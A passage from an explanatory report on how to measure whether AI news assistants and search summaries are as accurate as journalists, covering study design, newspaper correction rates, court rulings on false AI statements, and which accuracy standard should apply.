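where *p* is the error rate the researchers expect on both sides and *d* is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an assistant that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an assistant that is truly as good as the journalists an 80% chance of passing. For an error rate of 20% and a margin of five points, *n* is 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 answers per side.

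The number of answers needed depends heavily on the margin. A ten-point margin needs about 250 answers per side, and a two-point margin needs about 6,300. The number also depends on the true gap between the assistant and the journalists. At the five-point margin, about 370 answers are enough to show parity if the assistant is really three points better, but the study needs about 2,900 if it is two points worse.

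A five-point margin is also generous in relative terms, especially when the human error rate is low. If journalists get 20% of answers wrong, an assistant can make a quarter more errors than they do and still pass. If they get only 8% wrong, it can make over 60% more. Researchers who are unsure of the human rate should measure it in a pilot before fixing the margin, and they shouldn't change the margin after seeing the main results.

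### When the same questions repeat

The formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. In the EBU study, for example, each assistant gave about 675 answers to only 30 questions, or about 23 answers per question.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers to each question and *r* is the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If *r* is 0.1, which is only a guess, the divisor is 1 + 22 × 0.1, or 3.2, and the 675 answers are equivalent to about 211 independent ones. With that many on each side, the smallest margin a study could use at the same error rate and power is about 11 points, compared with about six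 for 675 independent answers.

Asking the same 30 questions more often hardly helps, because at this correlation they can never give more information than 300 independent answers. The table shows how many questions a study needs to match 1,000 independent answers.

| Answers to each question, per side | Questions needed | Answers needed, per side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
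| 10 | 190 | 1,900 |
| 23 | About 140 | About 3,200 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic when both sides answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for everyone raises both error rates, and much of its effect on the gap cancels out. A question that is hard for only one side still affects the gap, for example when the assistant keeps finding the same outdated page.

Answers by the same journalist are also alike, since some journalists are more careful than others. Sixty journalists who answer 20 questions each are therefore better than 12 who answer 100 each.

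### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most useful reporting rules for a human baseline, although it wasn't written for news. Besides the number of people and any differences from the AI test, developers who want full credit have to report:

- people's qualifications and how the developers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- the time and tools people had, how long they took on a typical question, and what motivated them to do well

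It also covers how much human graders agreed and whether anyone compared an AI grader with people or other AI graders. Nearly all of this would apply to news without changes. The summary checklist has no separate item on hiding authorship, so a news study should add one.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good AI test, one of which is that the test includes a human performance level. It weights every criterion equally, so omitting the human score lowers a test's rating about as much as failing to name its software licence. The paper is more helpful on uncertainty. Of the 24 tests it examined, 14 neither ran the same model more than once nor reported how uncertain the results were.

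Researchers often leave these details out. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline in Kang and colleagues' audit, 28 omitted the number of participants, and only one gave a time limit. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long AI texts and found that many left out details needed to repeat the work. AI companies' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and finds noticeable differences.

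Missing details don't prove that a study was careless. They do prevent readers from telling a careful baseline from a poor one.

### A protocol for a news-answer study

The study below tests whether an assistant's factual error rate is within five percentage points of the rate for journalists given 20 minutes and access to the web. Journalists would need about 400 hours to write their answers, and judging all the answers would take 4,800 ratings, so the study would suit a group of broadcasters better than a single newsroom. A quarter of the questions would be enough for a margin of ten points.

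1. Publish the plan first, including the definition of an error, the severity threshold, the margin and the method of analysis.
2. Draw 430 questions at random from recent audience searches and chatbot requests. Remove duplicates and questions with no factual answer, and replace them at random.
3. Use 30 of the questions for a pilot. Measure the human error rate, the judges' agreement and the correlation between answers, then rewrite the marking guide and increase the sample if necessary.
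4. Recruit 60 working journalists to answer 20 questions each, so that three different people answer each of the 400 remaining questions. Pay their normal rate for the time, plus a bonus for accuracy.
5. Give the journalists and the assistant the same instructions and a limit of 120 to 150 words. Ask the assistant each question in three new conversations, starting when the journalists start. Let the journalists search the web, but not use AI tools or read AI summaries.
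6. Record the time taken, the assistant's exact version and every page opened. Save copies of the pages.
7. Have an editor put all the answers into one format and split them into claims. Have a second editor check that the claims keep their meaning.
8. Give each question's six answers, in random order, to two judges who don't know who wrote them and don't work for a company with a stake in the result. Have them rate the answers separately against the facts at the time of writing.
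9. Send disputes to a senior judge who sees both judges' reasons but not their names or the writer's. Keep the original ratings.
10. Ask a separate group of readers to guess who wrote 200 of the answers, and publish how often they were right.
11. Calculate the gap and its 95% interval, allowing for repeated questions and for differences between journalists. Report parity only if the whole interval is below five points. Repeat the calculation counting an error when either judge objected, and again when both did.
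12. Publish the questions, answers, ratings, judges' reasons, times and pay, with the journalists' names removed.

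## Accounting for corrections and reach

The protocol scores each answer as it stands when the writer finishes. News organizations can still correct mistakes after publication, which the EBU sees as a difference between them and AI assistants. It argues that media organizations have "robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct" their errors, and it wants the same accountability for assistants. If the EBU is right, an error rate measured at publication is unfair to the press, but the best evidence on newspaper corrections gives little support to its claim that these processes are robust.

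### How often newspapers correct themselves

In 2007, Maier checked how often ten American dailies had corrected the errors that sources found in the earlier accuracy survey. According to Slate, which gives the clearest counts, the researchers had asked sources about 3,600 local stories, and about 69% replied. These sources reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

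Three percentages follow from these counts, and press accounts often confuse them.

| Count | Percentage | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 1,220 | 1.9% | Flawed stories that got a correction |
| 4 of 130 | 3.1% | Flawed stories that got a correction after the source complained |
| 23 of 2,615 | 0.9% | Errors corrected, if each correction fixed one error |

Maier's later article in Nieman Reports applies the 2% to flawed stories, which is the reading that fits the counts. Poynter (2007), the site of an American journalism institute, and the title of Maier's conference paper both give it as a share of errors, and Newswatch reports the 1,220 stories as 1,220 errors. In the same Nieman Reports article, Maier writes that 97% of errors went uncorrected, but that figure covers only errors that sources had reported to the newspaper. Stray's 3% figure for newspaper corrections matches this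 smaller group.

Corrections barely change a human baseline. In Maier's earlier survey, 48 of every 100 stories contained a factual error, and newspapers correct about one of those 48. An auditor who counted corrected stories as accurate would lower the error rate from 48% to about 47%, and even that assumes the correction fixed every error in the story.

Part of the explanation is that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about an error. Many of the rest thought the mistake too small to bother with, while others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate. But complaining barely helped. Newspapers corrected four of the stories that drew complaints, or 3.1%. If those four are among the 23 corrections, newspapers also corrected 19 of the 1,090 stories nobody had complained about, or 1.7%. With so few corrections, the difference could easily be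 chance. In 2009 The Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating from 2004. Yet according to research Maier cites, most American editors and reporters believed that a correction always follows a detected error.

Maier's study accepted the sources' claims of error, so it may make newspapers look more negligent than they were. Reporters in San Jose disputed 54% of the factual errors that sources alleged. If the same share of the 1,220 stories Maier counted as flawed were in fact accurate, the 23 corrections would cover about 4% of the rest.

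### Could serious errors be different?

Maier's data give only weak support to the defense that newspapers ignore minor errors, such as wrong ages, and correct the ones that matter. Stories that had many errors, had serious errors or ran on the front page seemed more likely to be corrected, but Newswatch reports that none of these differences was statistically significant.

Even if all 23 corrections went to stories with a serious error, newspapers could have corrected at least half of such stories only if there were 46 or fewer, which is under 4% of the flawed stories. That is possible, since very few sources in the Irish survey called an error serious. But if one flawed story in ten had a serious error, newspapers left at least 81% of those stories uncorrected. The European Journalism Observatory responds to Maier's findings by suggesting that newsrooms concentrate on reliably correcting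 errors that seriously misinform, though Maier's data can't show whether they already do.

Editors can raise the number of corrections they publish. The New York Times averaged one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints through email and a toll-free number. When NPR adopted a stricter policy in 2008, it posted almost as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The number of corrections therefore depends at least as much on editors' effort as on how many errors they make, and an outlet that publishes many corrections may be more careful than one that publishes few.

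Correction should also be easier online, because an editor can change the article itself and later readers will see only the right version. Porlezza and colleagues write that digital tools have "theoretically" made corrections easier. Some newsrooms document each change, but others "scrub" mistakes, a term Maier borrows from the journalist Craig Silverman, and a whole story may vanish without explanation. People who read the story before it was scrubbed get no notice of the error. Bloggers often argue that readers catch online errors quickly, but in 2009 Maier was still asking for independent research to test that claim.

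Professional rules alone seem to have little effect. Under the Swiss Press Council's guidelines, journalists should correct any article that proves false, yet Porlezza and colleagues found no corrections columns in Switzerland. Courts have more power, but their orders can now apply to AI companies too.

### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI Overview. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the Overview had linked two local publishers to subscription traps and fraud, partly by confusing them with companies that really were shady. The publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the text, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

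Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the legal reasoning. German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that an Overview is Google's own statement, because it reorganises its sources into a new account and makes claims the cited pages do not contain. They also rejected the defence that users should check the links. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have taken similar positions on other legal grounds. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling.

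A legal order is a poor substitute for routine correction, whether the defendant is a newspaper or Google. It requires a claimant with enough at stake to hire a lawyer, and no one will sue over the wrong opening date for a museum. It also comes after people have seen the error. The Munich court told Google to stop spreading the claims, but that did not correct them for people who had already read them and decided to avoid the two publishers.

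### How does an AI answer get corrected?

Late in 2025, the Toronto data analyst Stephen Punwasi saw a news story about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when Hogan had died. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, the reply was that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death. A Daily Mail headline just below the reply mentioned the death.

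A newspaper that made this mistake could amend the article and print a correction, but Google's answer appeared on one person's screen. If the next person to search got the right answer, Punwasi would have had no way of knowing, and an outside researcher would have had no record of either version. Maier could count newspaper corrections because newspapers print them, whereas researchers studying AI answers have to keep their own records.

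A correct answer on a second attempt does not prove that anyone fixed the error. The Star notes that Google can give an accurate answer and an inaccurate one to the same query seconds apart, and Full Fact found that chatbots' answers changed from day to day. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, compared successive Overviews and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. It concludes that Google keeps rewording a stable consensus. That may be true of broad themes, but the score is a weak test of facts. For example, Google told Oumi's testers that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in 1986. Correcting that answer would change only one digit, so the two versions would presumably score close to 1.

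A wrong AI answer can improve in several ways. The user can object, which at best fixes one conversation. The company can change its model or search system, or stop answering that kind of question. Or someone can correct the web page behind the answer. Web pages can change AI answers quickly, even when the pages are false. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a joke blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship for journalists, and a day later Google was citing the victory. A newspaper's correction could presumably spread just as quickly, so newsrooms that amend their old stories probably fix some AI answers too.

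An AI company that stores conversations could find the people who received a particular false answer and message them, which a newspaper cannot do. Finding them would be technically awkward because the same falsehood appears in many wordings, and some users would dislike a company searching their old questions. Still, messaging them would come much closer to the accountability the EBU wants than a small-print warning that AI can make mistakes.

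### When newsrooms publish AI text

AI writing does get public corrections when a news organization publishes it under its own name. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* describes an audit by the technology site CNET, which had used an AI tool to write 77 finance articles. After learning that one contained substantial errors, CNET checked the rest and corrected 41 of the 77 (53%). Its editor-in-chief said a small number needed substantial correction, while others had faults such as incomplete company names and vague wording. Some corrections replaced phrases that were not original. CNET told Vice that it was reviewing all the articles for further mistakes, "as humans make mistakes, too."

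CNET's 53% correction rate is about 28 times the rate in Maier's study, but this doesn't mean its articles were 28 times as likely to contain errors, since Maier's sources also found errors in about half their stories. CNET went back and checked every article, while the newspapers mostly waited for someone to complain.

Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen, according to a New York Times report quoted by Price (2025) in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries*. One article correctly said that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists could remove any that did not (The Washington Times, 2025). If the other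 1% were the three dozen it corrected, Bloomberg would have published about 3,600 summaries. If it published many more, either some faulty summaries stayed up or editors caught them before publication. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without knowing how many summaries Bloomberg published.

Other newsrooms have gone further than a correction. Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* describes one article that the Sun replaced entirely with an editor's note. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter who lost a job for publishing quotations an AI had invented. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette.

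For corrections, whether a publisher takes responsibility for the text matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. An auditor should give a newsroom's AI summaries the same credit for corrections as its human-written ones, and give a chatbot credit only for corrections that someone can document.

### One error or ten thousand

A correction's value also depends on how many people saw the error. Suppose a website publishes ten articles, each with 10,000 readers, and one is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives separate answers to 100,000 people and gets 10% of them wrong. Both have given false information to 10,000 people.

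The two cases differ in how easily anyone can find and correct the error. In the table, one reader in 1,000 notices an error and reports it, and the publisher or AI company then corrects it for everyone who saw it. The middle row covers an assistant that makes the same mistake for everyone who asks the same question, where 100 people ask each question.

| | Different errors | Readers of each | Chance that someone reports a given error | Readers reached by repairs |
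|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong article | 1 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | About 10,000 |
| Wrong answers shared by 100 people each | 100 | 100 | 10% | About 950 |
| Separate wrong answers | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% | About 10 |

The EBU's argument depends on the first row, which is too favorable to newspapers. On average, ten readers would report the wrong article. At the 3% success rate in Maier's study, ten complaints would lead to a correction only about one time in four, if each succeeded or failed independently. Newspapers have the better opportunity to correct their errors, but they seldom did so in Maier's study.

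Whether people read the same error or different ones also matters. If 10,000 people in one town read the same wrong closing time for the polls, the mistake could affect an election, but officials could correct it with a single announcement. Ten thousand unrelated errors are less likely to influence people in the same direction, but no single announcement could correct them all.

The harm from articles also varies more by chance than the harm from an assistant's separate answers. If each article has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten has a 35% chance of containing no errors and a 26% chance of containing two or more wrong articles. The number of people misinformed by the assistant's separate answers would nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. A short audit of a newspaper could therefore happen to cover an unusually good or bad week.

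### Shared and copied errors

Real AI answers probably belong in the middle row more often than the bottom one. Everyone who asks one assistant the same question relies on the same model, and often on the same web pages, as Germain's hot-dog example shows. This makes a mistake on a popular question more harmful but also easier to repair, because one change to the system can protect everyone who asks later.

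Newspapers also share errors through the news agencies that supply them. Porlezza and colleagues describe research by Breiden, who found that most factual errors in German agency copy were already in the press releases it drew on. Baerns found that newspapers multiplied the agencies' errors instead of fixing them. Porlezza and colleagues overstate this effect when they write that such errors "grow exponentially". If 30 papers print a faulty agency report, the error appears 30 times, and the number grows faster only if other outlets copy those papers.

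A copied error is harder to correct than one made by an assistant. The agency can send out one correction, but 30 editors have to decide whether to print it. The American and Swiss source surveys don't cover this problem because they excluded agency stories.

An auditor should count a copied or shared mistake as one error and record its total audience. If 30 outlets run the same mistake, counting it 30 times would make the press look more careless than it was, and leaving out the audience would hide most of the harm. The same rule applies when an assistant repeats a newspaper's mistake. Poynter warned in 2007 that uncorrected errors stay in databases and resurface in later work, and AI assistants that search the web now make it easier for them to resurface.

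### How many wrong search summaries are there?

In 2026 several outlets used Oumi's test of 4,326 searches to estimate how many wrong answers AI Overviews gives. Accuracy in the test rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. The Star's article multiplies the remaining 9% by the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles each year and gets tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, uses the same two numbers and gets 225 billion a year. But 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so Chandler seems to assume that only half of searches produce an Overview.

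The true share of searches that show an AI Overview may be much lower. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of 55,393 trending American searches run between 13 March and 21 April 2026.

| Searches that show an Overview | Wrong Overviews a year | Wrong Overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 450 billion | 51 million |
| Half | 225 billion | 26 million |
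| 13.7% | 62 billion | 7 million |

Even the last row is a rough guess. Over half of the searches Xu and colleagues ran were about sport, and they gave each query equal weight however many people had typed it. Google showed an Overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The rate was 7.5% for political searches, and the EBU left Overviews out of its audit partly because most of its core news questions did not produce one. But the overall rate jumped to 32.1% on 2 April, when the Artemis II Moon mission launched, so people may see more Overviews on some days when a big story breaks.

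Oumi's 9% error rate is no more reliable. It comes from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test AI models. Google objects that the set contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Xu and colleagues instead measured whether Overviews agreed with the pages Google cited. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with those pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, gave conflicting evidence on 1.4% and did not address another 7.0%. There was about one contradicted claim for every three Overviews. If these claims were spread randomly, about 30% of Overviews would contain at least one, over three times Oumi's error rate. Some of the contradicted claims were trivial errors, such as a statement that Artemis II would orbit the Moon when it would only loop around it.

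These totals do not measure how many people were misinformed. Many users skip the Overview, and others, like Punwasi, notice a contradiction further down the page. But Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so fewer people reach a page that might correct the error. The Decoder adds that Oumi did not test whether users would have got better answers from ordinary results.

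### Counting readers left misinformed

A better measure would count the people who still believe something false after a set time, such as 30 days. For each error that passes the severity threshold,

readers left misinformed = *R* × *b* × (1 − *c*)

where *R* is the number of people who saw the error before anyone fixed it, *b* is the share who believed it, and *c* is the share of those believers who have since learned the truth. Adding up the errors and dividing by the total number of readings gives a rate that an auditor can compare between a newspaper and an assistant.

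The next table again uses 100,000 readings, 10% of which will be wrong if nobody acts. It assumes that 80% of people believe what they read and that 10% of the believers learn the truth elsewhere within 30 days. A printed correction reaches another 5% of the believers.

| | Saw the error | Believed it | Still misinformed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed article, no correction | 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
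| Printed article, correction on day 3 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,800 |
| Separate AI answers, no repair | 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Online article or shared AI answer, fixed after 30% of readers have seen it | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,160 |

With these invented figures, the printed correction helps 400 people and the early fix helps 5,040, so speed matters far more than the printed notice. An AI company could act as fast as an online editor if it knew about the error. The early fix still leaves 2,160 people misinformed, which is a reason to publish a notice as well.

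Researchers could measure *b* and *c* by randomly assigning people to read a newspaper story, an assistant's answer or nothing, and later asking what they believe. The group given nothing would show how many people would have held the false belief anyway. Each person should answer only once, after a day, a week or a month, because being asked about a fact may prompt someone to look it up. At the end, researchers should tell everyone the truth. *R* is harder to estimate because, although publishers know roughly how many people open an article, only the AI companies know how often an assistant has given a particular wrong answer.

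The measure should count each person misled by an error once. Someone who reads the same agency error in three newspapers has one false belief, but adding up the papers' audiences would count that person three times. The measure leaves out harm to the people an error describes. The two Munich publishers could lose business even if most readers learned the truth within a month, so an auditor should report such harm separately.

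Thirty days is too long for some subjects. An error about a voter registration deadline does its damage by the day of the deadline, and an error about a medicine dose may do so within an hour. For errors like these, the auditor should count how many people are still misinformed when they have to act.

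## Deciding whether human parity is the right standard

Even if a careful study found that an AI assistant leaves exactly as many readers misinformed as journalists do, someone would still have to decide whether that is good enough. The EBU raises this question at the end of its audit but leaves it open, adding only that it will become more pressing if assistants improve.

There are four main views on how accurate an assistant should be. One is that it only has to match whatever its users would otherwise rely on, and another is that it has to do better than people. A more lenient view is that it can do worse than people where the alternative is no answer. The fourth is that it should meet a fixed editorial standard, however well people do.

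### The case for each standard

The argument for parity is that readers' alternatives to the assistant, such as a search engine, a newspaper or a guess, are also imperfect. Keeping readers from an assistant that errs less often than their own searches would leave them worse informed. Mike Caulfield came close to this position when he compared the chatbots' propaganda results with what students might manage. CNET offered a weaker version when it defended its AI articles by saying that humans make mistakes too, which is true but doesn't show that humans make as many.

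Mark Walters, an American radio host, asked a court to hold AI to a stricter standard than people. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. No newspaper could meet that standard, because every editor knows the paper will print some errors.

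There are better reasons to hold AI to a higher standard than people. A mistake by a popular assistant can reach everyone who asks the same question, and fixing it can protect all of them. An AI company can also test its product on thousands of questions before releasing it, which nobody can do with reporters. If AI errors are easier to prevent, it is reasonable to expect fewer of them.

German law has long been lenient towards search engines because people need them, and the same reasoning supports accepting less than human parity from AI. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that search engines need not check pages before listing them, because people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines. Similarly, if no reporter attends a council meeting, residents may be better off with an AI summary that misses some decisions than with no summary, provided they know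 it is unreliable.

It is harder to say when people have no alternative. LG München I (2026), the Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews, quotes the 2018 ruling but does not extend its leniency to them. The judges reasoned that ordinary links already let people navigate the mass of information online, so an Overview is convenient but not essential.

Full Fact is the clearest supporter of a fixed standard. It wants machines to meet the standards "we expect from people in public life", which can be very different from how politicians behave. Full Fact's team can score chatbots on its five criteria without testing people.

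A fixed standard also doesn't fall when people get worse. Suppose a newspaper dismisses half its editors and its error rate rises from 8% to 12%. An assistant with an error rate of 11% would go from failing the parity test to passing it without improving. Parity could also become circular as more journalists use AI, since the human baseline would then include AI errors. But someone has to choose the number for a fixed standard, and a number that nobody can meet would keep out services that help people.

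### Is the human rate acceptable?

Parity is a sensible goal only if people's own error rate is tolerable. Maier found factual errors in 48% of newspaper stories, but the published averages don't show how many of the errors were serious, so the finding doesn't settle whether that rate is tolerable. Someone who thinks nearly all of the errors were trivial can accept parity, but suspecting that a minority were serious is good reason to want better. Requiring parity separately for serious errors would avoid part of this dispute.

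Driverless cars raise the same question. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so cars that only matched them would still be very dangerous. But cars that crashed even slightly less often would save lives, so more people would die if we waited for perfect ones.

The human crash rate is also hard to measure. In 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, estimated that police never hear about 32% of crashes that injure someone or about 60% of those that only damage property. Anyone using police records therefore has to multiply the human rate by about 1.5 for injury crashes and by 2.5 for property damage. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, make this kind of adjustment before comparing its cars with human drivers. The correction is fair, but it makes the company's cars look better, so readers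 should see the figures with and without it.

The equivalent adjustment for newspapers would be much larger. The ten newspapers Maier studied corrected about one in 53 flawed stories, so using published corrections as the human baseline would make journalists look over 50 times as accurate as their sources thought they were. News errors are also harder to count than crashes, because misinformed readers usually don't know they are misinformed, while drivers nearly always know when they have crashed.

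### Do people expect more of machines?

If the public insisted on fewer errors from AI than from people, that would be a practical reason for a stricter standard, even if the demand were unfair. The evidence of such a demand is mixed. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a paper on how people judge all AI systems for the actions of one, cites a survey about algorithms that score borrowers and predict reoffending. Respondents underestimated how many errors the algorithms made, and would accept even fewer than they estimated. This shows people have high expectations of algorithms, but they may have equally high expectations of bank managers and judges.

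*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, found little sign of a double standard. Students reported five tutor mistakes of this kind when they thought the tutor was human and five when they thought it was an AI, though they excused human and AI mistakes differently. One student called an AI tutor's mistake "expected" and supposed that AI doesn't remember much. Another said "We humans make mistakes" after a human tutor briefly marked their correct answer wrong. Students reported too few mistakes for the study to rule out a modest difference in tolerance.

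The kind of error may matter more to people than who made it. In the first experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that looks for people in images. The average rating was 95 when the AI made no mistakes, 66 when it made plausible misses and 53 when it made implausible ones. An audit that only counts misses would treat plausible and implausible misses as equal.

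Many of the strangest chatbot errors, such as Copilot's self-contradictory answer about Pope Francis, are implausible in this sense. People may reasonably take such an error as a sign that the system could fail anywhere. But readers can spot it easily, so it may mislead fewer of them than a plausible wrong number would.

People's standards also depend on what they are using AI for. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found a robust gap between the accuracy people require at work and in private. The survey did not establish why, but one plausible reason is that mistakes at work affect other people. The same assistant could therefore be accurate enough for settling an argument at home but not for writing text that a newsroom publishes.

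### Do readers trust AI too much?

The case for a stricter standard is stronger if readers believe AI more readily than they believe people. Suppose a newspaper and an assistant both get 20% of their answers wrong. If readers believe 60% of what they read in the newspaper and 80% of what the assistant tells them, the newspaper misinforms 12 readers in 100 and the assistant misinforms 16. To misinform no more readers than the newspaper does, the assistant would need an error rate of

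20% × 60 / 80 = 15%

Trust also helps readers when the answer is right. In this example, 64 readers in 100 learn the truth from the assistant, compared with 48 from the newspaper. Higher trust therefore justifies a stricter standard only for someone who cares more about the four extra people misinformed than about the 16 extra people informed. Many people would care more about the four if the question were about a medicine dose.

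It isn't clear that readers trust AI more than they trust journalists. BBC research with the polling company Ipsos found that a third of British adults completely trust AI summaries. That is more trust than the audits justify, but the EBU gives no matching figure for human summaries. *What the public wants*, an article for journalists about audience research, reports that only 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans.

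These results can both be true, because someone may worry about what AI will do to journalism and still believe the summary on their screen. Some users have also learned to be careful. Stanford HAI reports that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots have seen information there that they thought was inaccurate. About a third found it hard to tell what was true, so suspicion didn't always help them. None of these surveys measured how often people believe a particular false answer, which is the figure the calculation needs.

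### Who do readers blame?

Anyone harmed by an error can reasonably demand a say in the standard, including news organizations harmed by errors they did not make. The BBC and Ipsos research found that audiences blame AI providers for faulty answers but also hold the news organization named as the source responsible, because they think a trusted source should guard against others misrepresenting its work.

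It is harsh to blame a broadcaster for the errors of an AI assistant it doesn't control. The EBU found that 15% of answers that used a participating broadcaster's content misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including faulty quotations. A broadcaster could lose trust even if the assistant made no more mistakes than the broadcaster's reporters, because it would be blamed for both sets of errors.

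Blaming the publisher is fairer when the newsroom chose to use AI. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate survey of 2,000 people in Britain, reports that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI but still hold media brands directly responsible. It also reports that 43% would be more likely to trust AI in news if someone fact-checked the results. A newsroom can provide that check, while someone using a chatbot alone usually has to do it themselves.

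### What standard do courts apply?

Courts have so far decided few cases about false AI statements, and none of the main ones depends on how often the system is wrong. Walters lost to OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge gave three separate reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters had suffered no damage that the court could compensate.

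The journalist, Frederick Riehl, was an unusually well-prepared reader. He knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen several warnings. OpenAI's expert testified that the answer also contained contradictions and other "red flags", according to ABA Journal. Within about 90 minutes, Riehl established that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The case therefore gives little guidance about a user who trusts a polished answer.

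On negligence, the judge asked what procedures "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have used, and found that Walters had offered no evidence. This standard compares how carefully companies work, not how many errors they make. An AI company could have taken reasonable care even if its error rate was higher than a newspaper's, or been careless even if its rate was lower.

The choice of which publishers to compare against also matters. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets its own industry standard. If courts compare AI companies only with one another, the whole industry could fall short of ordinary journalism without any company being negligent. Comparing them with newspapers would require courts to decide which newspaper procedures make sense for a system that writes millions of answers a day.

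Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that warnings may carry less weight as people come to trust AI. A disclaimer protects a company on the theory that users don't take the answers at face value, and that theory becomes harder to defend if most users do.

A later American case shows why warnings may not be enough. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made in 2025, including invented criminal convictions. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the claim, relying partly on Walters and on its own disclaimers. The judge refused in July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Unlike the Georgia court in Walters, which ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, the Delaware court did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen.

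Starbuck also says that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. Both sides treat him as a public figure for now, so he will have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ignored complaints could help prove that, even if Google's tools were almost always right about everyone else. The court has allowed the case to continue but has not found Google liable.

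Starbuck's evidence about reach is weaker. He alleges in his complaint that false statements reached 2,843,917 people, but the number comes from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a tool he accused of constantly making things up. Adams accepted the number only as a possibility that later evidence might confirm or refute.

Another pending case may test what happens when a false answer causes a financial loss. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a claim by LTL LED that customers cancelled contracts because of a statement Google's AI had fabricated. LTL LED wants over $100 million in damages. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a state court in Minnesota.

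The Munich court (LG München I) came closest to treating an AI company like a newspaper. German courts already hold publishers responsible for a front page that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would tell the reader more. The court applied the same reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, and added that they would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The publishers who sued asked only that Google stop repeating the claims, not for damages, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless.

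Connor reports that Google responded to the ruling by saying it works to ensure the "vast majority" of Overviews are accurate. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the complaint of a publisher whom Google has falsely linked to fraud. The publishers' lawyers first complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced a similar accusation. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time of the judgment, searches returned different text warning users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

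Some commentators want companies to answer for their chatbots' statements much as they do for their other statements. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that a company should not be able to honor its chatbot's statements only when that suits the company. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, makes a similar case for American courts. Vetrugno adds that a company's board can be accountable for an AI system without understanding every output, as long as the board can control the system.

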